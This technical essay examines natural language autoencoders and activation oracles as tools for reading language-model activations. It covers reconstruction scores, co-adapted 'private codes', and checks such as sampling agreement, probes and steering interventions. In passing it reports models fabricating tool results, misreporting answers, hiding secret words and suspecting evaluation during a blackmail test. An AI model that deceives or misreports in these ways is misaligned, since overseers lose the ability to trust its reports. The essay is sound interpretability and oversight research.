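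A claim is stronger evidence when it appears unprompted than when it answers a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about the prompts that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. If they had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, the oracle could have guessed yes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an oracle answers yes to this question in 80 percent of cases where the model represents the user as Russian and in 40 percent of cases where it doesn't. A yes then only doubles the odds that the model represents the user as Russian. Suppose also that an NLA mentions Russian in 20 percent of the first group of cases and 0.2 percent of the second. The NLA misses far more cases than the oracle, but a mention multiplies the odds by 100.

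Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs have no similar cue to rely on. This is true for the topic of an explanation, because the fixed prompt does not mention Russian users or locks. An NLA should bring up Russian only if something in the activation makes it likely. But the prompt always asks for several text snippets, and the warm start teaches the verbalizer to fill them with quoted examples and a description of the last token. Both push the NLA to write a quotation, whether or not the activation contains one.

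## Why a good reconstruction score does not certify the details

NLA training appears to include a safeguard against invented quotations. The reconstructor has only the explanation to work from, so an explanation full of errors ought to produce a poor estimate of the activation and earn a low reward. If that is right, a high reconstruction score is evidence for everything in an explanation, including its names and quotations. The argument has four steps:

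1. The reconstructor receives only the explanation, so whatever its estimate gets right about this particular activation came through the text.
2. The estimate is close to the activation.
3. The explanation therefore carries most of the information that sets this activation apart from others.
4. The claims in the explanation are therefore true.

Steps 1 to 3 are reasonable for an NLA with a high FVE. Step 4 does not follow, because a text can carry information without being true. If a thermometer always reads five degrees too high, anyone who knows about the error can work out the temperature. The reconstructor can learn to correct for errors in the same way, since it trains on this verbalizer's explanations and the activations they came from. Other errors may make no difference to the reconstruction because the rest of the text carries enough information.

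Step 4 can fail badly. Zhang and Turner's NLA, which was first trained on false summaries, reconstructed activations well even though almost all its claims were wrong. We don't yet know how much a wrong detail lowers an ordinary NLA's reconstruction score.

### The cost of naming the wrong king

A small invented example shows why the cost can be low. Suppose every activation has length 1 and consists of two parts. One part points in a direction $t$ that stands for the topic, the Joseon court, and makes up 90 percent of the activation's squared length. The other part makes up the remaining 10 percent and points in one of five directions, $k_1$ to $k_5$, one for each king the passage might be about. All six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the five kings are equally likely. The activation for a passage about king $i$ is then

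$$h = \sqrt{0.9}\;t + \sqrt{0.1}\;k_i$$

If an explanation conveys only the topic, all five kings remain possible. The estimate with the smallest average error points along the average of the five possible activations:

$$m = \sqrt{0.9}\;t + \frac{\sqrt{0.1}}{5}\,(k_1 + k_2 + k_3 + k_4 + k_5)$$

The squared length of $m$ is $0.9 + 5 \times 0.1/25 = 0.92$. Rescaling $m$ to length 1 gives an estimate whose average cosine with the true activation equals the original length of $m$, $\sqrt{0.92} \approx 0.959$. The squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so it averages about 0.082.

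Suppose the explanation also names a king and is correct 30 percent of the time, with the wrong answers spread evenly over the other four. The best reconstructor gives the named king a weight of 0.3 and each of the others 0.175. The squared length of the average becomes $0.9 + 0.1 \times (0.3^2 + 4 \times 0.175^2) \approx 0.921$, and the reconstruction error falls to about 0.080.

| What the explanation conveys | Average squared error |
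|---|---|
| The topic only | 0.082 |
| The topic and a king, right 30% of the time | 0.080 |
| The topic and a king, always right | 0 |
| A wrong topic | 2 |

The last row shows the case where different topics, and their details, are also at right angles to one another. Getting the topic wrong then lowers the score about 25 times as much as leaving out the king. Naming a king scores slightly better than leaving him out, even if the name is wrong 70 percent of the time.

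Guessing a name improves the score on average because the reconstructor learns to discount names. If it treated every name as correct, its error would be 0 after a right name and 0.2 after a wrong one, or 0.14 on average, so leaving the king out would score better. But the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's actual explanations, including those with wrong names. In the example, its error is 0.062 after a right name, 0.088 after a wrong one, and 0.082 after none, so a wrong name adds less than 0.01 to the error compared with no name.

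Reinforcement learning still favors the right name, by 0.026. This advantage depends on how often the names are already right. If they were right 90 percent of the time, a right name would score 0.18 higher than a wrong one. If they were right only 20 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, the difference would be zero. Training therefore favors correct names least when the names are least accurate.

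The example also shows how little the FVE depends on details. If the average activation over the whole corpus is close to zero, the baseline error is about 1, and explanations that never name a king reach an FVE of about 0.92. Real NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8, so the variance they fail to explain could easily include most details.

Real activations do not divide so neatly, and the 10 percent figure is arbitrary. Getting a detail wrong would lower the score more if that detail made up a larger share of the activation. If the activation did not contain the detail at all, the explanation could give any version of it without lowering the score.

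### Deleting claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed one claim at a time from explanations by the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA and measured the change in reconstruction error. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the passage increased it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

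The kings example gives the same ordering. Deleting a correct name raises the error from 0.062 to 0.082, and deleting a wrong one lowers it from 0.088 to 0.082. Reconstruction can therefore favor true claims on average and still give little reason to reject any particular false one.

Deleting a false claim can also remove correct information. The *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* did not appear in the passage on Korean records, but its title contains the name of the dynasty, so deleting it removes a clue to the topic along with the false detail. Claims about themes are also true more often than claims about details, so part of the greater damage from deleting true claims than from deleting false ones may come from losing more of the topic.

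In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, and that truth matters only because true claims tend to be closest. They reason that if the score measured truth, a false claim would score equally badly whether or not it was related to the passage.

Šekrst and Geld also cite the rate of false claims, which stayed flat during training. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, training should make false claims rarer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe this. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstruction objective does not favour accuracy. The example with the kings suggests that it may favour accuracy, but too weakly to have much effect while names remain unreliable.

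### Changing one claim at a time

A more precise test leaves a claim in place and changes only its content, for example by replacing one Joseon king with another. The topic stays the same, so any effect on the reconstruction must come from the name. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto ran this test on 1,517 specific claims that the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B made about ordinary web text, choosing claims that a language model had judged salient.

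He measured reconstruction on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h}, h) - f}{1 - f}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructor's estimate, and $f$ is the average cosine between estimates and mismatched activations. The unedited explanations scored 0.84. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if changing it lowered the score by more than a set threshold.

| Drop in score required | Grounded claims | 95% interval |
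|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

Noise probably doesn't explain many of these cases, since 95 percent of edits with no real effect changed the score by less than 0.017. The quality of the edits matters more. One editing model changed a single claim and nothing else in only 68 percent of its edits. Most of its faulty edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. Dingeto therefore used Gemma-4-12B instead, which made valid edits 99 percent of the time.

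He describes the figure of about 2 percent as a lower bound because the score is not very sensitive. In a control experiment where the activation certainly encoded a topic, the score recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. If the score missed details at the same rate, the true figure would be $2.1/0.28$, or about 7.5 percent, but it may well miss details more often than topics.

A claim that fails the test may still be true, and the activation may still contain it. In the example with the kings, when names are right 30 percent of the time, changing a right name to a wrong one lowers the cosine from 0.969 to 0.956. That drop of 0.013 is below all three thresholds, even though the activation contains the king and the reconstructor makes some use of his name. Repetition could also make a grounded claim fail. If "rabbit" had been changed in one paragraph of the explanation of the carrot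 couplet, the others would still have conveyed the same thing.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out what the score depends on. Paraphrasing an explanation kept 89 percent of the score, and masking its function words kept 85 percent, but masking its content words left only 4 percent. The score therefore depends on the content words as a group, although changing one specific claim hardly ever affects it. This makes sense if many words together convey the gist and the reconstructor relies mainly on that.

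When the reconstructor received the original passage instead of an explanation, the score was only 0.27, far below the scores of explanations that mostly get the details wrong. Yet no description of a text can be more accurate than the text itself. Dingeto attributes part of the gap, but not most of it, to the reconstructor's specialization in the style of the explanations.

### A true account against a near copy

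A reader may have to choose between two explanations of the same activation that differ in a single detail. Denamganaï points out that NLA training never involves this kind of choice, since the loss only compares one estimate with one activation. An explanation can therefore be good at distinguishing its activation from many others without helping the reader rule out a false account of it.

The near-chance result described earlier comes from a test of this idea, again on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï took one activation from near the end of each of 40 chatbot conversations and treated the NLA's explanation of it as correct. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote altered versions of each explanation, changing one, two or four claims and keeping 96 to 98 percent of the words. In one, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same.

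The NLA's reconstructor then took the place of a human monitor. It turned each account $c$ into an estimate $R(c)$, and the account with the higher value of

$$\cos(R(c), h)$$

won the comparison. This favors the NLA, because the reconstructor trained together with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human monitor would not have.

The reconstructor matched an explanation to the right activation out of 40 in 95.0 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. When rival explanations replaced the originals, it still succeeded in 94.9 percent of cases.

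The original explanation won 60.2 percent of comparisons against versions with one claim changed. The 95 percent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, so the result is compatible with guessing, though there may still be a weak preference for the original claims. The result rests on only 35 conversations, partly because it excludes the one-claim edits that a judge model found had not changed the meaning, which were more than half of them. Six methods that swapped in other words without deliberately falsifying a claim all gave results between 48 and 51 percent.

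Geometry explains why a changed claim has so little effect. The estimate already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. A small sideways step hardly changes the distance to a target. If the step is exactly at right angles, the new angle $\theta$ satisfies

$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

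which gives about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for one-claim rivals was also 0.06 degrees on average, compared with 23.86 degrees for an account of a different conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claims did.

The test's main weakness is that it assumes the NLA's explanations are true, which Denamganaï acknowledges but could not verify. Lek and colleagues checked explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B against the text and found that more than 90 percent of their claims failed. Many of the rivals may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, in which case there would be no reason to expect the original to score higher. The results show that the score barely changes when a claim is changed, but they don't show how well it would distinguish a correct name from a wrong one.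 Testing that would require starting with claims already checked against the conversation.

### False words that work as a code

Most of the wrong details discussed so far barely affect the reconstruction. But a false word can also matter to the reconstruction if the verbalizer and the reconstructor have come to use that word with a different meaning from its ordinary one.

Suppose a verbalizer happens, early in training, to write "market" slightly more often for stories set in a forest. Training on these pairs shifts the reconstructor's estimate for "market" towards the activations of forest stories. Writing "market" about a forest now gets a higher reward, so the verbalizer does it more often, which strengthens the link further. None of this depends on the ordinary meaning of "market".

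Dingeto calls such wording a co-adapted private code, meaning that it is false, that the reconstruction depends on it, and that it works only for the pair that trained together. He looked for these codes in his template stories. The explanation of the story about Mia in the forest scored 0.94. He then changed its five details one by one.

| Detail in the explanation | True? | Drop in score when changed |
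|---|---|---|
| Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| market | no | 0.10 |
| mirror | no | 0.11 |
| paint | no | 0.14 |
| shell | no | 0.00 |

The one true detail hardly affected the score, while three false ones affected it a lot. "Paint" is the clearest case because the activation can't contain an activity that comes later in the story. If changing "paint" makes the reconstruction worse, the word must convey something else about the activation.

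Codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs. The share of claims that were grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

To find out whether the codes were private, he gave the explanations to an independent reconstructor, which had been trained to rebuild the same model's activations but never on that verbalizer's output. For this reconstructor, "market" had no special link to forests. In the parts of the explanations that contained codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 percent with the original reconstructor to 8–23 percent with the independent one. True claims remained grounded, whereas they should have become less grounded too if the independent reconstructor were simply worse. An independent reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same result.

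These results from tiny models don't show that codes are common in ordinary NLAs. Dingeto found a similar pattern with Pythia-160M, where changing a stated word lowered the score noticeably in 48 percent of cases, but only 6 percent of the words were true. He doesn't report a test with an independent reconstructor for that model, so some of those false words may have helped reconstruction in the ordinary way, by being related to the right topic.

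For larger NLAs, the evidence points against codes but does not rule them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in the Claude NLAs' explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points, and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarizing the explanations or removing their contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also discard information.

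Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in the released Qwen NLA and mostly did not. For each of 60 conversations, an outside model rewrote the explanation without changing its meaning. The typical rewrite moved the estimate by only 2.1 percent of the distance to another conversation's explanation, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2 percent. However, 5 percent of the rewrites moved it by over a quarter of that distance, and these could not be identified from their wording.

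Paraphrasing can only detect codes that depend on the exact wording. If an explanation uses "market" to stand for a forest, a paraphrase might replace it with "bazaar" and a French translation with "marché". The reconstructor is a language model, so it may well treat these words alike and rebuild the forest activation from any of them. The paraphrased explanation would then keep its score and still be false. Anthropic's results therefore make codes in spelling, word choice or formatting unlikely, but they provide little evidence against false statements that work as codes through their meaning.

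An independent reconstructor is a better test for codes of that kind. Audrey Anurin ran the closest test on released NLAs, giving one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. According to Denamganaï, the explanations remained usable, but the switch lowered reconstruction quality by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60 percent of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Codes could account for some of this drop, but so could differences in how the two models represent the same text. A second reconstructor for the same target model, trained separately from the verbalizer, would help distinguish these causes.

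### Identifying a state and explaining it

All these tests concern claims about the text, but researchers mainly want to know what the model is doing. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score is even less informative about that, because identifying an internal state is different from explaining it.

Suppose an explanation states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part describes what the activation does. If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words happened to change the reconstructed activation.

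Even two correct descriptions can differ in how much they explain. In the experiment with Dallas and Austin, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first shows how the model got from the question to its answer. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to identify him and still be wrong about what he did that night.

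What an activation does depends on the layers after it, but an NLA's reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the activation's own layer. Two models could be identical up to that layer and different afterwards. They would produce the same activation for any text, so any given explanation would receive the same score for both. Yet the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news could be true of only one of them.

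An obvious objection is that a single word in an explanation can clearly matter. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in explanations, the reconstructed activation changed enough to alter the target model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that it shows only that the word picks out a particular state. Steering could have the same effect whether the model holds a belief about rewards or the activation simply represents the model's instructions. They add that the evidence for any effect on behavior came from steering the model and observing its output, not from the reconstruction score.

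An activation may well encode a plan or an expectation, as it seems to have done with the rabbit. Mentioning the plan then helps to identify the activation, so an explanation that gets the plan's content right can score higher. But the score can't confirm that the model goes on to carry the plan out.

### What the score was meant to do

Defenders of NLAs can reply that Anthropic never offered the score as proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reconstruction as a training signal and acknowledge that it does not ensure the explanations are true. They advise readers to look for themes and treat explanations as hypotheses, and they support their case studies' conclusions with other methods, such as attribution graphs, steering, and inspection of the training data.

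Šekrst and Geld agree that the paper does not treat a good reconstruction as proof that the details are correct. They are more critical of Anthropic's public announcement, which described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and of press reports that went further. Dingeto also acknowledges the paper's warning, but argues that people still judge these NLAs mainly by their reconstruction score.

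Some evidence supports using the score as a training signal. In the three Claude NLAs, explanations became more useful for recovering known facts as the FVE rose. Some gains were small, though, and the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent on classification questions. These results compare averages over many explanations from the same NLA at different stages of training, so they provide little evidence about any single claim.

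The FVE is also an unreliable way to compare NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than both Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations.

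## Checking a single claim

A reader who wants to rely on one claim, such as the name of a king, needs better evidence than the reconstruction score. In Denamganaï's test, that score was only slightly better for the original explanations than for falsified versions. Other checks range in effort from looking at the source text to running an experiment on the target model, and each works only for some kinds of claim.

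### The source text

The easiest way to check a claim is to compare it with the text the target model had read. If the claim names one king and the text names another, the claim is wrong. A judge model can make this comparison for thousands of claims. When it has to quote its evidence, as Lek and colleagues required for supported and contradicted claims, a person can verify each verdict in seconds. An "unsupported" verdict has no quotation, so a person has to search the whole text to confirm it, which is slow for a long transcript.

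The comparison can make a correct forecast look false, and it can't test claims about what the model believes or plans, which are usually the ones an auditor cares about.

### Neighboring tokens

A reader can also run the verbalizer on the tokens just before the one being checked. If the target model's activations encode a king's name across those tokens, the name may appear in several explanations in a row, whereas a name the verbalizer guessed may change from token to token.

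Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the last ten tokens of each text, using the Opus 4.6 NLA. They counted how often each claim in the final token's explanation also appeared in the explanations of the earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Part of this effect may arise because general claims tend to both recur and be correct. "Korean history" fits every token of a passage about Korean history and is usually correct, while an invented quotation may appear only once. Recurrence may therefore help less in choosing between two names than the overall result suggests. The test also covered only claims about the text, so applying the result to claims about plans is an extrapolation.

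The Claude NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation, so checking ten positions produces about 5,000 tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, full coverage would produce about five million tokens of explanation.

True claims do not always recur. Bazzani and Mossing ran NLAs on models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to do clerical tasks with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Explanations from anywhere in the made-up passage were about equally likely to reveal the invention, with phrases such as "mock license records". Requiring claims to recur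 would work well in the second test but would throw out many correct answers in the first.

Where a claim appears can also be informative. When Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged calculation tool, the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

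If an explanation doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the activation doesn't encode it. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but even the explanations of tokens right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion.

Another option is to vary the text instead of the position. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for sparse autoencoder features that respond to names. It keeps the name fixed while changing the place, object, sentence structure and other name in the prompt, then measures how much the feature's activation varies relative to its average. Explanations can be tested the same way. A claim about a name should remain when the rest of the passage changes and disappear when the name changes. This requires access to the target model, since each new version of the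 text needs a new activation.

### Repeated samples

Running the verbalizer several times on the same activation shows how strongly it favors a claim, which a single explanation does not reveal.

This check assumes that answers with a factual basis should agree, while invented ones should vary from sample to sample, as described in *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models. Its version draws five responses and splits each into claims. For each pair of responses, it divides the number of shared claims by the total number of distinct claims in the pair. Two explanations that make four claims each and share two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. To check a single claim, a reader can count how many samples contain it.

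Bauer and colleagues used a secret-word game to measure how much more accurate an activation oracle is when its repeated answers agree. The target model gives hints about a word but never writes it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle was right in 46.6 percent of cases. They then drew ten answers per case at temperature 1 and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases were left.

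Out of 1,000 cases, the filter would keep 194, of which about 183 would be right and 11 wrong. Without it, about 466 answers would be right, so the filter removes more than 500 wrong answers but also about 280 right ones. This makes it useful to someone who will act on every answer that remains, but a poor choice for someone looking for leads to investigate.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

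*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether the share of samples that agree on an answer matches the chance that the answer is correct, so that agreement in nine of ten samples would mean 90 percent certainty. It used the same game with 20 secret words, four oracles, and 6,000 cases per oracle.

A confidence measure is well calibrated if answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure how far it is from this, the researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

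$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose an oracle gives 100 answers. It has 90 percent confidence in 60 of them, and 45 of those (75 percent) are right. It has 30 percent confidence in the other 40, and 14 of those (35 percent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 15 + 0.4 \times 5 = 11$ percentage points.

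A measure can have a low ECE without being useful. The oracle in the example is right 59 times out of 100, so giving every answer a confidence of 59 percent would produce an ECE of zero but wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 if confidence is assigned at random).

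They compared five measures:

| Confidence measure | ECE, Qwen3-8B | ECE, other three oracles | AUROC, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 25.5% | 3.7–15.1% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement of 20 samples, temperature 1 | 5.7% | 13.4–17.7% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number the oracle writes when asked | 58.2% | 56.2–78.3% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 42.5% | 6.9–18.1% | 0.64–0.81 |
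| Forced choice among the 20 words | 7.8% | 8.0–13.1% | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't work as a check on its claims. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave one right and one wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", both with 100 percent confidence. But agreement among samples was 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

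Forced choice gave the best separation on every oracle. The researchers computed the probability of each of the 20 words and took the most probable one, instead of letting the oracle write freely. This also raised accuracy from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent, because almost all wrong answers in free text were words like "secret" or "password" that were not among the 20. But an auditor rarely has a complete list of possible answers, and forced choice always returns a wrong answer if the right one is not on the list.

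For free text, agreement is the safest of these measures, but its reliability depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle's samples agreed even when they were wrong, and the ECE reached 61.3 percent. At 1.75, it was 4.0 percent. Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers are enough to find a good temperature, which is the one where average agreement matches accuracy. Ten samples give most of the benefit. On Qwen3-8B, the ECE was 24.0 percent with three samples, 6.9 percent with ten and 5.7 percent with twenty.

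These figures may not carry over to other kinds of claim. Even within the game, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83 percent of the time when the word was "moon" and 12 percent when it was "rock". An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no similar cases with known answers to calibrate on. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that ranking the answers by confidence matters more in that situation, because the auditor can check the most confident ones by hand first.

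### When the verbalizer expects the wrong name

Recurrence and agreement both fail when the verbalizer has a strong expectation that happens to be wrong. Suppose it writes "Jungjong" with probability 0.9 for any passage about the arrests of 1519, and this particular passage names a different king. The chance that at least eight of ten samples contain the wrong name is

$$0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.9^{9} \times 0.1 + 45 \times 0.9^{8} \times 0.1^{2} \approx 0.93$$

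If the verbalizer's probability for the wrong name were 0.4, the name would pass the agreement check only about 1 percent of the time. Requiring agreement therefore removes weak guesses but not strong ones. Checking neighboring tokens doesn't help either, because their activations come from the same passage and lead the verbalizer to the same guess. The wrong name would appear in about nine of ten explanations there too.

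The verbalizer's 90 percent confidence could even be perfectly calibrated, if 90 of 100 such passages do name Jungjong. The filter would keep about 93 of the 100 cases, and about 9 of those would be wrong, so the error rate would be about 10 percent with or without the filter. All the errors would be in the unusual passages, where a reader most needs the explanation to be right.

Calibration also fails if the expectation comes from a bad warm start, such as training on the false summaries in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. If an NLA trained on them tends to make one false claim for a certain type of text, the same claim will appear across its samples.

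The secret-word game is an easy case because little in it makes the oracle likely to give one particular wrong word, apart from generic answers such as "secret", which a reader can recognize as useless. Ordinary text about a Korean king makes particular wrong names much more likely, so the 94.3 percent is probably too optimistic for names in such text.

A control activation can show when a detail comes from a strong expectation rather than from the activation being explained. The reader replaces the king's name in the passage, runs the target model again, and samples explanations of the new activation. If "Jungjong" appears in nine of ten explanations for both versions, the reader can't use it to tell which king the text names. If it appears in nine of ten for the original and one of ten for the control, the name is nine times as likely to appear when the passage names him. The oracle that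 answered "the number 10" to four different arithmetic problems would fail this test, although its answer to any one problem might look convincing.

A different verbalizer is a less reliable control because it may be biased toward the same detail. Three verbalizers all invented warfarin for the same patient, probably for this reason.

### Probes and features

A probe for the claimed property gives evidence that doesn't depend on the verbalizer's writing habits. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, jaisood points out that if a probe can recover something from the activations, the NLA received that information too.

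A probe is easy to run once the reader has enough labeled examples, but it can make the same mistake as the verbalizer. If nearly all the training passages about 1519 name Jungjong, the probe may learn to detect the year instead of the king, and both will then be wrong about a passage about 1519 that doesn't name him. To prevent this, the examples should include passages about the same events with different names.

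Even a good probe can be wrong about a single activation. Suppose it detects the name in 90 percent of the passages that contain it and falsely detects it in 10 percent of the others. If one passage in ten contains the name, half of the probe's detections will be false. A negative result is hard to interpret unless the target model's training kept the property readable.

If a sparse autoencoder already exists for the layer, checking its active features takes little effort. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between features and NLA explanations, but noted that the explanations are often more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history fits an explanation that names Jungjong as well as it fits one that names any other Joseon king. Agreement with features therefore mostly confirms the gist of an explanation, which is usually right anyway.

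Some features are more specific. In the rigged-tool case, one feature stood for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92, so they could distinguish the model's own answer, 491, from the tool's 492.

A claim can be true even if the sparse autoencoder has no feature that matches it. In the version of Haiku 3.5 trained on the made-up Oxford study, the sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations did mention that idea, which correctly explained the model's behavior.

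### Interventions on the target model

Neither probes nor active features show whether the model uses the information, so testing a claim about what drives the model's behavior requires an intervention. The simplest intervention is to change the prompt, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They also used an edited explanation to steer the model from "rabbit" to "mouse".

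Their experiment with rewards has a better control. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The NLA's explanations mentioned that even numbers were rewarded, so the researchers changed this to "penalized" and computed how the edit changed the reconstruction. They averaged this change over five explanations of the same activation and added the average at a single token, the closing bracket of the formula's tag. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations.

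The edit made odd answers more common than a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the activation. But comparing the edit with a random vector doesn't rule out that other meaningful edits would have the same effect. An edit to an unrelated claim, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter control. The behavior also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

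A failed intervention is weak evidence against a claim, since the edit may have missed the layer or tokens that matter. Interventions are also unsuitable for checking claims about the text, since the text can contain details that don't affect the model's output.

### An order for the checks

Suppose a coding assistant writes the number 42 into a program where a calculation should be. The NLA's explanation of that token contains four claims: the code is Python, the file is called *billing.py*, the next line will return the number, and the model expects an automated test that covers only this case.

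The reader checks the source text first, because this takes little effort. The code is Python, but the file has a different name, so the reader drops the claim about the filename. To check the prediction about the next line, the reader has the target model continue the text a few times. The transcript contains no mention of tests, so the last claim remains unresolved.

The next step is to sample ten explanations of the same activation and one for each of the ten tokens before it. Together, these explanations run to about 10,000 tokens. If only one of the ten samples mentions a test, the claim probably isn't worth pursuing. If eight do but the explanations of the earlier tokens don't, the claim is still worth pursuing, since the model may represent the test only when it writes the number.

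Before any check that takes more work, the reader should run a control, for example on a program in which 42 is a legitimate constant. If the explanations mention a narrow test just as often for that program, the verbalizer probably associates tests with code of this kind, and the claim loses most of its value.

If earlier checks haven't ruled out the claim, checking the sparse autoencoder's features is quick, although a feature for software testing wouldn't confirm that the model expects only one case. A probe is worth the effort if the reader wants to ask the same question about many transcripts.

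Finally, the reader intervenes by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the tests cover hundreds of cases and, separately, by steering the model with an explanation edited in the same way. For comparison, the reader also steers it with a random vector and with an edit to the file name. If the model writes a real calculation much more often after the changes about tests, but not after the other two, that is good evidence that its expectations about testing affect its code.

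## Training verbalizers to invent less

Checking claims one by one would take less work if verbalizers made fewer false ones. The easiest way to reduce false claims is to train verbalizers to write less, so a falling error rate can be misleading. In the test with the ten fictitious patients, every verbalizer invented at least one name. The answers written without any context contained no invented names, but they contained no correct ones either.

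### Omission, vagueness and invention

A verbalizer that doesn't give the right detail can leave it out (omission), describe it too generally to be wrong (vagueness), or give a false one (invention). Training that reduces one of these failures often increases another, so each needs its own score. Zhao and colleagues' results for patients' names illustrate this. AVPO is the verbalizer they propose, and the last column gives the share of correct names among the names given. All figures are percentages.

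| | Correct | Invented | No name | Correct among names given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 5 | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| AVPO | 3 | 10 | 87 | 23 |
| No context | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |

LatentQA gives the most correct names, but it also gives ten false names for every correct one. AVPO rarely gives a name, and when it does, it is still wrong about three times in four.

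Which is better depends on how much harm a false name does. Suppose training gives a verbalizer 1 point for a correct name, 0 for no name, and $-c$ for a false one. If the verbalizer's best guess is right with probability $p$, naming someone pays off when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

In the earlier example with five possible kings, the most likely king had a probability of 40 percent. With $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 33 percent, so the verbalizer should name him. With $c = 1$, the threshold is 50 percent, so the verbalizer should leave him out.

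A penalty of this kind discourages guessing, but it can't supply a name that is missing from the activation. The usual NLA reward includes no such penalty. The remedies researchers have tried differ in which of these problems they address.

### Questions an oracle can answer

Bauer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to LatentQA's training questions, which often ask for specific details of a complicated prompt even though the activation may not contain those details.

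They designed new questions to be answerable from the activations but not through text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the nearby text and answers from that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle received activations from the first part only. For example, a question might ask which method the model will try next, when the first part doesn't reveal it but the model may already have chosen one.

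Sonnet had no access to the activations, so it had to guess which questions could be answered from them. As a better-founded method for future work, Bauer and colleagues suggest writing questions about topics that recur across many NLA explanations of the same activation.

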